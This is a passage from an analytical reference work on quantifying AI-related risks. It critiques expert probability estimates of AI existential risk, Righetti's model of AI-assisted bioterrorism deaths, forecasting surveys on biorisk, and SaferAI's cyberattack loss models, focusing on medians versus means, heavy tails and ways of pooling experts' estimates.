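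Experts may also have imagined different harms. Someone thinking of financial losses and someone thinking of deaths could give the same risk very different probabilities, and the authors say that the thresholds for different kinds of harm might not be equivalent. They describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not measured frequencies, and use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks.

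### The case against using such numbers in policy

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on forecasts of AI existential risk. They accept such forecasting as academic work, but think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to those people. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a trusted theory, or personal judgement, and that all three fail for AI.

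Nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened, so its probability can't be estimated from past cases, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them to large ones, but no comparable theory covers technological progress or governments' response to it. Estimates therefore depend on judgement, and they vary enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The median for forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%.

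A forecaster's track record is little help in judging their estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet the first would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under another based on squared errors.

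They also see reasons why the estimates may be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Pooling forecasts does not correct a bias that most of the forecasters share. The logarithmic rule also gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event happens, so a forecaster who is unsure does best by reporting the mean of a range of probabilities, which can be far above the median. This last point is weaker than the others because the mean is also the right number for a bet, as the two urns show. Reporting it is a mistake only if the range is wrong.

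Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating a pooled guess as a measurement, but their case for what governments should do is weaker. They oppose restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but as one reader replied, such policies should also help if the risk is high. They answer that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof, but this is a political principle that uncertainty about the probability does not establish.

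### A die with three unseen faces

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. Lohn uses evidence theory, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an analyst leave part of the total unassigned instead of dividing all of it between "yes" and "no".

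Its example is a six-sided die. Someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. The die may have one to four stars, so the chance of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports a star, which is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the share that counts against a star, which is 4/6. Ignorance is the difference between the two, which is 3/6.

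To give a single probability, the person has to assume something about the unseen faces. If one in three of them has a star, as with the faces already seen, the probability is 1/3. If each is equally likely to have a star or be blank, it is 5/12. Turning over another face narrows the interval to between 2/6 and 4/6 if it has a star, or between 1/6 and 3/6 if it is blank. Once the person has seen all six faces, belief, plausibility and probability are equal, and the only uncertainty left is aleatory.

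For AI risk, Lohn proposes recording each expert's view as three numbers that sum to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which makes catastrophe fairly implausible, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which is a guess based on almost no evidence. The sceptical and concerned groups could both assign 0.0005 to catastrophe and still give estimates that differ by a factor of 250, only because the sceptics think they have strong evidence against it.

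Lohn converts the three numbers to a probability by dividing the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties. When there is little evidence, small changes in the certainties can change the result greatly. Swapping the 0.001 and the 0.003 changes the probability from 25% to 75%, although 99.6% of the total is ignorance in both cases. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give about 50% either way.

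### Combining experts who disagree

Dempster-Shafer theory also leaves open how to combine experts' judgments. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The remaining 85% and 80% could be ignorance or confidence that no catastrophe will happen. When the experts' beliefs conflict, Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflicting part as ignorance.

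| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| All confidence in no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All confidence in no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Confidence in no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Confidence in no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

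In the second row, the probability that the two experts contradict each other is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. The probability that they agree on catastrophe is 0.03, and dividing this by the remaining 0.71 gives 0.042. The result is lower than either expert's figure because the experts count as separate sources of evidence under this rule, and both think a catastrophe is unlikely. Newbold and Daigneault made the same assumption when they multiplied the climate studies. Lohn instead recommends a version of geometric pooling for experts who have read the same research.

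Lohn acknowledges that the rules can lead to paradoxes. Suppose one witness to a murder is 99% sure that the cook did it, another is 99% sure that it was the gardener, and each gives the butler a 1% chance. Dempster's rule keeps only their one point of agreement and gives a 100% probability that the butler is guilty. Under Yager's rule, the belief in the butler's guilt is 0.0001 and almost all the rest is ignorance.

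### What an interval gains and loses

An analyst can replace a probability with a range by using belief and plausibility or by placing bounds directly on the probability. An analyst who is also unsure about the size of a harm can draw two exceedance curves, which show the highest and lowest probabilities that the harm exceeds each size. Risk analysts call the space between the curves a probability box.

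A range of probabilities can come from how a person bets. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who would bet on an event at odds that imply a 1% chance and against it at odds that imply 10%, but would take neither side in between. A single probability would not show this reluctance. A range also lets the analyst avoid assumptions about dependence. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and nobody knows how their failures are related, both fail together somewhere between 0% and 10% of the time. A single figure of 1% would assume that the failures are independent, which common-cause failures in reactor studies show to be a mistake.

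A drawback of using ranges is that they widen quickly when multiplied. If each of Carlsmith's six premises has a probability between 40% and 80%, their product lies between 0.4% and 26%. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost only if the risk is above 5%. The range includes values above and below 5%, so a decision-maker must add a rule, such as planning for the upper end. A single probability would give an answer, but it would rely on assumptions about where in the range the truth lies.

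Plausibility, the upper end of the estimate, is high for almost any hazard that people know little about. If nobody has evidence for or against a hazard, its plausibility is 1, so plausibility alone cannot show which of several poorly understood hazards deserves more money. Lohn expects that large plausibility figures may motivate stronger action on AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of evidence as a reason not to restrict AI.

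The ends of a range are also judgements. Raising the upper limit for each of the six premises from 80% to 90% doubles the upper limit of their product, from 26% to 53%. Asking experts for belief and plausibility does not remove this difficulty, and Lohn says policymakers should be as sceptical of those answers as of probabilities. The answers may be less accurate than probabilities, because forecasters have had more practice with probabilities.

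## Expected deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism

Estimating deaths from bioterrorism requires both the probability of an attack and a distribution of how many people it would kill. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes such an estimate for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. Several AI companies test whether their models could help someone misuse biology, but the test scores don't measure how much the danger to the public has changed. Righetti's model is meant to estimate that change from the scores. It covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic.

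### Six parameters

The model multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
2. the share of them who could do the technical work
3. the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles, including the police
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
6. the number of deaths in such an epidemic

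Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups and adds the results. The table gives the central values, with an arrow where the AI scenario changes them.

| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Technical success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Practical success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
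| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The report labels the third row as the share who would be caught, but its totals make sense only if the row shows the share who succeed. Its summary also gives 33%, but the results tables give 26%.

In the AI scenario, a trial has found that AI raises the technical success of science graduates by 10 percentage points, and a panel of judges has rated plans made with AI help as satisfactory. Righetti nevertheless leaves practical success unchanged, assuming that AI's help roughly offsets the lower average ability of the additional people who reach that stage.

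If a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, these central values give a yearly probability of an epidemic of about 0.16% without AI help and 1.1% with it. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold in the simulation, but the probability rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are in groups less likely to try. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the probability without AI help and a fifth with it.

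Righetti also assumes that everyone except the biologists is twice as likely to try if AI makes success more likely. Without that assumption, the central values would give about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. No trial of laboratory skills could measure this effect, and Righetti warns that such interactions are hard to measure but that ignoring them could cause a large underestimate.

### Combining the evidence on intent

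The fourth parameter, the rate of attempts, is among the least certain. Case histories of people who sought chemical, biological or nuclear weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggested about 0.1 per million people. Experts and forecasters in a survey gave much higher estimates, from 1 to 100 per million biologists.

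Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the survey question, and so gave the survey less weight than the historical comparisons. The resulting estimate for biologists was 0.3 per million, with a 90% interval of 0.03 to 3. The report doesn't assign numerical weights, but giving a weight of 0.1 to a survey estimate of 10 per million and 0.9 to an estimate of 0.3 per million would produce a weighted mean of about 1.3 per million, more than four times Righetti's central estimate.

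For the fifth parameter, the survey answers to an underlying question formed two clusters. Righetti gave these answers little weight and relied more on private conversations with experts, which led to a range of 10% to 40%. A smooth range with one peak can represent a view that few of the experts hold. Marzocchi and colleagues' treatment of the two clusters for Redding raised the same problem.

### One hundred thousand runs

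To estimate the uncertainty that the central values leave out, Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation 100,000 times, each time drawing a new value for every parameter and multiplying the values together. Most parameters that can take any positive value have a lognormal distribution, and those that must lie between 0 and 1 have a beta distribution, which is confined to that range.

Eleven reviewers then made their own estimates. Six were subject-matter experts, and five were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of forecasting other events. The table gives central estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets. For the reviewers, each number is the median of their answers.

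| | Yearly probability, baseline | Yearly probability, AI scenario | Yearly deaths, baseline | Yearly deaths, AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% [0.02–1.4%] | 1.0% [0.15–13%] | 2,000 [146–35,000] | 14,000 [1,200–305,000] |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% [0.01–1%] | 0.6% [0.1–3.3%] | 2,000 [100–68,000] | 8,000 [550–250,000] |
| The six experts | 0.2% [0.01–1%] | 0.6% [0.08–4.3%] | 5,000 [58–237,000] | 7,000 [500–550,000] |

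The web page for GovAI's report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives lower probabilities as Righetti's own conclusion, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Both figures match the reviewers' medians.

### Expected deaths that are medians

An expected value is a mean. Righetti describes the figures of 2,000 and 14,000 as expected deaths, but according to the chart notes, they are medians. The probabilities of 0.15% and 1.0% are also medians, while the 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is what Righetti calls a "range mean" between 100,000 and 10 million.

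This is why multiplying the central values does not give the reported figures. In the baseline, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, almost twice the reported 2,000. In the AI scenario, the product is about 26,000, but the reported figure is 14,000.

In an invented example, the yearly probability of an attack is equally likely to be 0.05%, 0.15% or 0.45%, and the death toll is equally likely to be 100,000, 1 million or 10 million. The nine combinations give expected deaths of between 50 and 45,000 a year.

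| Calculation | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Median probability × median toll | 1,500 |
| Median of the nine products | 1,500 |
| Median probability × mean toll | 5,550 |
| Mean probability × mean toll | 8,017 |
| Mean of the nine products | 8,017 |

In this example, multiplying the medians gives the median of the product because both lists are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as lognormal distributions are. Multiplying the means gives the mean of the product whenever the quantities are independent. Multiplying a median by a mean gives neither the median nor the mean of the product.

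If yearly deaths follow a lognormal distribution with Righetti's published interval, the mean is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths in the baseline and 58,000 in the AI scenario. The increase due to AI is about 50,000 deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 in Righetti's summary. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti takes from US government guidance, the increase amounts to a yearly loss of over $400 billion instead of about $100 billion. Anyone comparing the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it would prevent needs the larger figure, provided the distributions are right.

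### Which distribution of deaths

The main text says epidemics follow a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, and become rarer still above about 1 million deaths. The appendix lists the parameter as lognormal. Neither passage gives an upper bound. The bracketed figures, 0.1 million and 10 million, are the 5th and 95th percentiles by the report's convention, but the text also describes them as the sizes of two outbreaks, Ebola and one slightly smaller than Covid-19.

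Righetti's mean of 2.5 million fits an untruncated lognormal better than a power law that ends at 10 million. A lognormal with a 90% interval of 0.1 million to 10 million has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. The mean of a power law confined to that range rises as the tail index falls, but it approaches only 2.15 million as the index approaches zero.

The simulation results do not quite fit that lognormal either. The published interval for the probability spans a factor of 70, and the death toll spans a factor of 100. Together they should give yearly deaths that span a factor of about 530, but the published interval spans a factor of only 240. A narrower lognormal for the death toll, with a median of about 1.3 million and an interval spanning a factor of about 30, would reproduce both the 2,000 and its interval. Its mean would be about 2.3 million, so the simulation may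 have used the same average but a narrower range than the one in the table.

In a further scenario, AI also helps to discover more dangerous viruses. Righetti gives an average of 10 million deaths per epidemic, with an interval of 0.1 million to 100 million. An uncut lognormal with that interval has a mean of about 29 million, but cutting it off at 100 million lowers the mean to 9.8 million, almost exactly the stated average. The average in another scenario matches an uncut lognormal, so comparing the two scenarios means comparing different treatments of the tail as well as different viruses.

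It is also unclear whether the range is epistemic or aleatory. The appendix calls the quantity average severity, which would make the range epistemic, expressing doubt about the average. But Righetti set the ends of the range by the size of particular outbreaks, and variation between outbreaks is aleatory. If the range is aleatory, every run should multiply the probability by the same mean toll, about 2.7 million deaths. The median would then be 4,000 deaths a year in the baseline (interval about 530 to 37,000) and 28,000 in the AI scenario (interval about 4,000 to 340,000). As in the four-path tree, the classification changes the median but not the mean.

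### Cutting the lognormal

In the instructions to reviewers, Righetti tests truncation on a lognormal with the same interval as the model's death toll. Its mean is 2.7 million without truncation and 1.7 million when truncated at 10 million. Righetti presented the truncated version as a close match for an invented "true" distribution, with a 50% chance of 10,000 deaths, a 40% chance of 100,000 and a 10% chance of 10 million. The instructions list the mean of that distribution as 1.4 million, but it is about 1.05 million, so even the truncated lognormal's mean is about 60% too high.

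The next table extends the test to higher cuts. The figures for 30 million and 100 million come from a separate calculation for this reference, not from Righetti.

| Upper bound on deaths | Mean deaths per epidemic | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.66 million | |
| 100 million | 2.59 million | −3% |
| 30 million | 2.28 million | −15% |
| 10 million | 1.67 million | −37% |

The cut at 10 million has a large effect because the 5% of epidemics above that level account for about 40% of the mean. Only about 1 epidemic in 2,000 exceeds 100 million, so a cut there has little effect. (The chance given in the instructions to reviewers, 1%, is about 20 times too high.) An analyst who is sure the distribution is lognormal can therefore set the bound anywhere above 100 million without changing the mean by more than 3%.

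The historical sources Righetti consulted have much heavier tails than the lognormal. Apart from one influenza study, most of them imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4–1.1 million. In the lognormal, epidemics of that size account for only 3% of the mean. The model's mean therefore matches the historical average but comes mostly from much smaller epidemics.

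The upper bound matters again if the tail follows a power law. The table below, also a separate calculation, uses the lognormal up to 10 million deaths and a power law for the top 5%, ending at one of three bounds. Every entry has the same median of 1 million and 90% interval of 0.1 million to 10 million.

| Tail above 10 million deaths | Mean, bound of 100 million | Mean, bound of 1 billion | Mean, bound of 8 billion |
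|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 2.6 million | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |
| Power law, tail index 1.5 | 2.6 million | 2.9 million | 3.0 million |
| Power law, tail index 1 | 2.9 million | 3.9 million | 4.9 million |
| Power law, tail index 0.62 | 3.1 million | 5.7 million | 11.3 million |

Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail index of 0.62 from historical epidemics. With that index and an upper bound near the world's population, the mean is more than four times the lognormal's and lies above the 95th percentile. Mean deaths per year rise by the same factor in both the baseline and the AI scenario.

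A heavier tail would hardly change the headline median of 2,000 deaths a year. A run with more than 10 million deaths per epidemic can fall below that only if its yearly probability is below 0.02%, which is the 5th percentile. Nearly all such runs are therefore already above the median, and making them worse does not move it. Reporting medians makes Righetti's results robust to the choice of tail, but it leaves out most of the harm that a heavy tail would add.

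Forecasters in the survey, especially the subject-matter experts, thought epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data imply, which gives some support for a lighter tail. Righetti suggests this may be because a virus that could kill that many people is much harder to design. The survey showed participants information on past epidemics, so Righetti treats their answers as a check on the estimate and not as independent evidence.

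### Medians of the reviewers' percentiles

Righetti combined the reviewers' estimates by taking the median of their 5th percentiles, the median of their central estimates, and the median of their 95th percentiles. The result looks like one person's 90% interval, but it can be much narrower than the 90% interval obtained by averaging the reviewers' probability distributions.

For example, three hypothetical reviewers might give central estimates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, each with a lognormal distribution whose interval runs from a tenth of the central estimate to ten times it. Righetti's method would combine these into an estimate of 0.1%, with an interval of 0.01% to 1%. A linear pool with equal weights would have the same median, but its interval would run from about 0.002% to 4.4% and its mean would be about 1%.

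The first of these summaries is identical to the eleven reviewers' published baseline. If all eleven had given that distribution, the mean would be about 0.27%. A panel whose members differ a hundredfold can have the same summary but a mean almost four times higher, so we cannot tell from the summary whether the reviewers agree. For some parameters, individual reviewers' intervals did not overlap.

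Taking each median separately can also produce a set of figures that no expert believes. The experts' median probability triples in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for yearly deaths rises only from 5,000 to 7,000. If one expert had given all four figures, they would imply that epidemics are less than half as deadly when AI helps to cause them. More likely, the medians came from different experts.

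The reviewers read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered. This gave them more information than most survey respondents have, but the report acknowledges that it may also have anchored them to Righetti's numbers. Similar medians are therefore weak evidence that the original estimate was right.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

In a larger study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters directly estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, without modeling the steps. They then revised their estimates under various assumptions about what AI systems could do and what safeguards were in place.

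| Assumption | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Institute then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025. Much of the experts' higher estimate therefore depended on a condition that was already true, though learning this did not oblige them to adopt 1.5% as their new forecast.

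Righetti's baseline of 0.15% is half the Institute's 0.3%. Righetti attributes the gap partly to laboratory accidents, which the model excludes because it counts only deliberate attacks. The model's threshold is also lower, at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000. This makes little difference under the model's lognormal distribution, in which 95% of the epidemics kill more than 100,000 people, but under a power law that starts at 10,000 deaths and has an index of 0.5, only 32% would. The agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation, because Righetti used the survey as evidence for several parameters and recruited the five superforecasters from among its participants.

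The 0.3% covers every epidemic above the minimum size, so calculating expected deaths also requires a distribution of death tolls. If 0.3% is the right probability, the expected toll is at least 300 deaths a year. It is about 8,000 with the lognormal used for Righetti's interval, and about 36,000 with the heaviest of the power-law tails above. The survey also asked about death tolls, and the participants' doubts about epidemics with more than 100 million deaths favour 8,000 over 36,000.

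### Spread among the forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute plotted its 2025 medians with 95% confidence intervals. These intervals, like the one in Saeri and colleagues' study, do not show how much the experts disagreed.

A follow-up study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams et al.), surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They estimated the probability of an outbreak in 2028, caused by humans deliberately or by accident, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

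These figures imply an arithmetic mean of at least 0.33%. It could be far higher, because the quartiles do not show how high the top quarter of answers went. If those answers averaged 5%, the mean would be at least 1.3%, more than four times the median. A cost-benefit calculation that treats every respondent as equally credible requires the arithmetic mean rather than the published median.

The follow-up mainly tested how forecasters would react to evidence. In a trial by the non-profit Active Site, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some using only the internet and others also using AI models from summer 2025. The median forecaster had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

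Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. Parry and colleagues interpret this convergence as growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the results, so some may simply have moved toward the group.

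The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in skill roughly doubled the risk. In Righetti's model, an elevenfold gain among science graduates, together with the other assumed changes, multiplied the risk by seven. These results differ less than they appear to, because the forecasters' baseline includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states, which would be about equally likely no matter how much AI helped novices.

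## Expected losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common, and criminals have already used AI in some of them, so analysts can start from recorded losses, whereas Righetti had to estimate how often people would attempt a kind of attack with almost no precedents. The records of cyberattacks are incomplete because victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations and attackers rarely disclose their failures.

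In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a method for estimating these losses and used it to model nine kinds of attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists it among the few methods proposed so far. The method's results depend heavily on how SaferAI combined experts' answers and on its choice of a distribution with a fixed upper limit.

### Nine scenarios and four factors

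Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate each scenario's expected yearly loss as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

For example, if 200 groups each make 50 attempts a year, a tenth of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000, the expected loss is $500 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the expected loss rises about fivefold.

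The scenarios range from amateurs tricking small firms by email to government units stealing weapons designs. SaferAI chose them from hundreds of combinations of attacker, target and method, favouring attacks that are already common and that AI seemed likely to help with. The nine results therefore do not add up to the world's total cyber risk.

An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' activities into 14 types. The analyst estimates each step's probability given that the earlier steps succeeded, as with Carlsmith's premises, and can therefore multiply the probabilities. Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others.

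The network's top nodes are the AI system's scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. For each factor, experts considered increasingly difficult problems from one of the two sets and estimated the factor's value if each problem were the hardest one the AI could reliably solve. SaferAI reports results for three levels of AI: none, the best systems of late 2025, and a system that can solve all the chosen problems.

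The figures without AI come mostly from data that predate its wide use by attackers, and one cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by giving an expert a model in which they had falsified three of twelve probabilities. For all three, the expert's comments were closer to the original value than to the false one. For one step, they had changed 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. This shows that a reviewer can catch large errors, but the researchers had warned the expert that some values might be false, which would make a reviewer more suspicious than usual.

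### One expert at a time

Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI in one scenario, in which criminals lock a small firm's files and demand a ransom. Each expert gave 50 sets of answers, discussed them with the others, and then revised them. Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert, with equal probability, and draws every factor from that expert's distributions.

By contrast, a single run of Bates's simulation of AI existential risk could combine answers from six people. Combining answers this way can change an estimate considerably. In a hypothetical panel of nine experts, six expect 1,000 successful attacks a year at $100,000 each, while the other three expect 4,000 at $400,000 each.

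| How each run draws the two answers | Median yearly loss | Mean yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the same expert | $100 million | $600 million |
| Each from a separately chosen expert | $400 million | $400 million |

Mixing different experts' answers in the same run quadruples the median loss and cuts the mean by a third. It also produces many runs with a loss of $400 million, which nobody on the panel expects. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids these runs and preserves the effect of any general reason an expert has for giving high or low answers.

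The result is a mixture, the same as from a logic tree with nine branches, each weighted 1/9 and ending in one expert's distribution of losses. As in the 1990 reactor study, equal weights spare the analysts from judging who knows most, but they give an unusual opinion a large influence. If eight experts expect a yearly loss of $100 million and the ninth expects $10 billion, the mean is $1.2 billion, and the ninth expert's estimate accounts for 93% of it. If that estimate had a weight of 1/100, as in the earthquake guidelines' example, the mean would be about $200 million.

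Mistakes get the same weight as careful answers. One of SaferAI's experts gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI.

The mixture also uses the experts' stated ranges without adjustment. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as someone who took the disagreement seriously might. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts may therefore have been consistently overconfident or underconfident, although an expert who disagrees with the group may be right.

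### A distribution with an upper limit

For each factor, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. The program then fits a distribution to these answers. It uses a beta distribution for probabilities, as Righetti did, and a PERT distribution, which is a rescaled beta, for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

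A PERT distribution has a lower limit a, an upper limit b and a most likely value m. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

The upper limit has a weight of one-sixth in the mean, so raising it by $6 million raises the mean by $1 million if the lower limit and most likely value stay the same. With limits of $20,000 and $1 million and a most likely value of $100,000, the mean is $237,000, and the upper limit contributes 70% of it.

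The formula treats the expert's best guess as the most likely value. SaferAI cites research suggesting that people tend to report this value when asked for a central estimate. But if the expert meant $100,000 as the mean, the fitted mean is more than twice that amount. Britton and colleagues found a similar problem with a supplier's failure rate.

The program chooses a and b by finding the limits that best reproduce the experts' stated ranges, so b depends on the shape of the distribution as well as on the expert's opinion. The shape limits b to at most about 2.2 times the 95th percentile, and the 90% interval to a factor of at most about 44. Some of Righetti's intervals spanned a factor of 100, which no PERT distribution could match.

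The next table compares three invented distributions for the damage per attack. All three have a 90% interval from $20,000 to $456,000.

| Distribution | Median | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Chance of more than $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT with an upper limit of $1 million | $138,000 | $175,000 | $750,000 | 0 |
| Lognormal | $96,000 | $150,000 | $1.8 million | 1 in 150 |
| The same PERT up to the 95th percentile, then a power law with a tail index of 1, up to $1 billion | $138,000 | $323,000 | $22 million | 1 in 44 |

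The PERT has a higher mean than the lognormal because it puts more of its probability in the upper part of the shared interval. A bounded distribution can therefore give a higher expected loss than an unbounded one. But the PERT cannot represent the case in the third row, where rare, very expensive attacks almost double the mean.

Murray and colleagues chose bounded distributions because they can be skewed in either direction and exclude impossible values. This is a good reason to use them for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Dollar losses have no such natural limit, and the fitted limit has no physical basis of the kind Hanks and colleagues demanded for earthquake shaking. The method paper mentions the lognormal as an alternative for costs, but SaferAI left it out to keep the method simple.

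*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) models the loss per incident in each industry as lognormal, using published medians and 95th percentiles, and acknowledges that this still understates the extreme tail. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) holds the harm per successful attack fixed and assumes that AI changes only the number of attacks and their chance of success. This avoids estimating how AI changes the harm per attack, but it rules out the possibility that AI makes the worst attacks more damaging.

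### Skewed estimates from the human experts

In the small-firm ransomware scenario, the human experts' answers produced a distribution of expected losses whose mean lies above the middle 50%. By the experts' estimates, there is more than a 75% chance that the true expected loss is below the mean. A lognormal distribution has a mean above its middle 50% only if its 90% interval spans a factor of at least 85.

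The published result does not show whether one or two experts caused the skew or whether most of them gave skewed answers. In the invented panel with one very worried expert, the mean also lies far above the middle 50%, even though eight of the nine agree. The difference matters when deciding how much to spend on defence, because a single outlying opinion is easier to investigate than a doubt that everyone shares.

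The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may partly be because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit.

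The tail of the combined distribution also grew heavier as the assumed AI became more capable. Tails at different levels of AI were compared after subtracting the median from each distribution and dividing by the width of its middle 50%, so that a larger average loss alone could not make a tail look heavier. Much of the change probably arose because the experts had some evidence about the systems of 2025 but had to guess about stronger ones.

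When the spread of possible losses grows with AI capability, the median understates the increase in expected loss. If losses are lognormal and stronger AI triples the median and raises σ from 1.4 to 1.8, the mean rises almost sixfold. Murray and colleagues compare means in their main charts, but *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's later summary for a general audience, shows median losses. A reader who needs the expected loss has to look for a different number, as with Righetti's headline deaths.

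### Simulated experts

The study with human experts covered one scenario, cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model (LLM), to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the small-firm scenario to compare their estimates with the humans'. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the formula multiplies three quantities. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage are each half the human estimates, the expected loss is an eighth as large. In the full model, the humans sometimes expected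 AI to increase losses by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did.

The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another and gave narrower ranges, especially for highly capable AI. Unlike the tails of the human experts' combined distribution, theirs did not grow steadily heavier. If the human experts are right, the results for the eight scenarios without human estimates probably understate both the expected losses and the uncertainty about them. No record of actual losses shows which group is closer to the truth.

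Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the small-firm study in *Scalable Delphi* with two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber report. Both models' probability estimates were again close to the humans'. When the assumed AI was very capable, Opus estimated larger increases in the number of attackers and attempts than the humans did, while GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to theirs. Estimates from simulated experts are therefore not always too low, and they can depend on which model is used.

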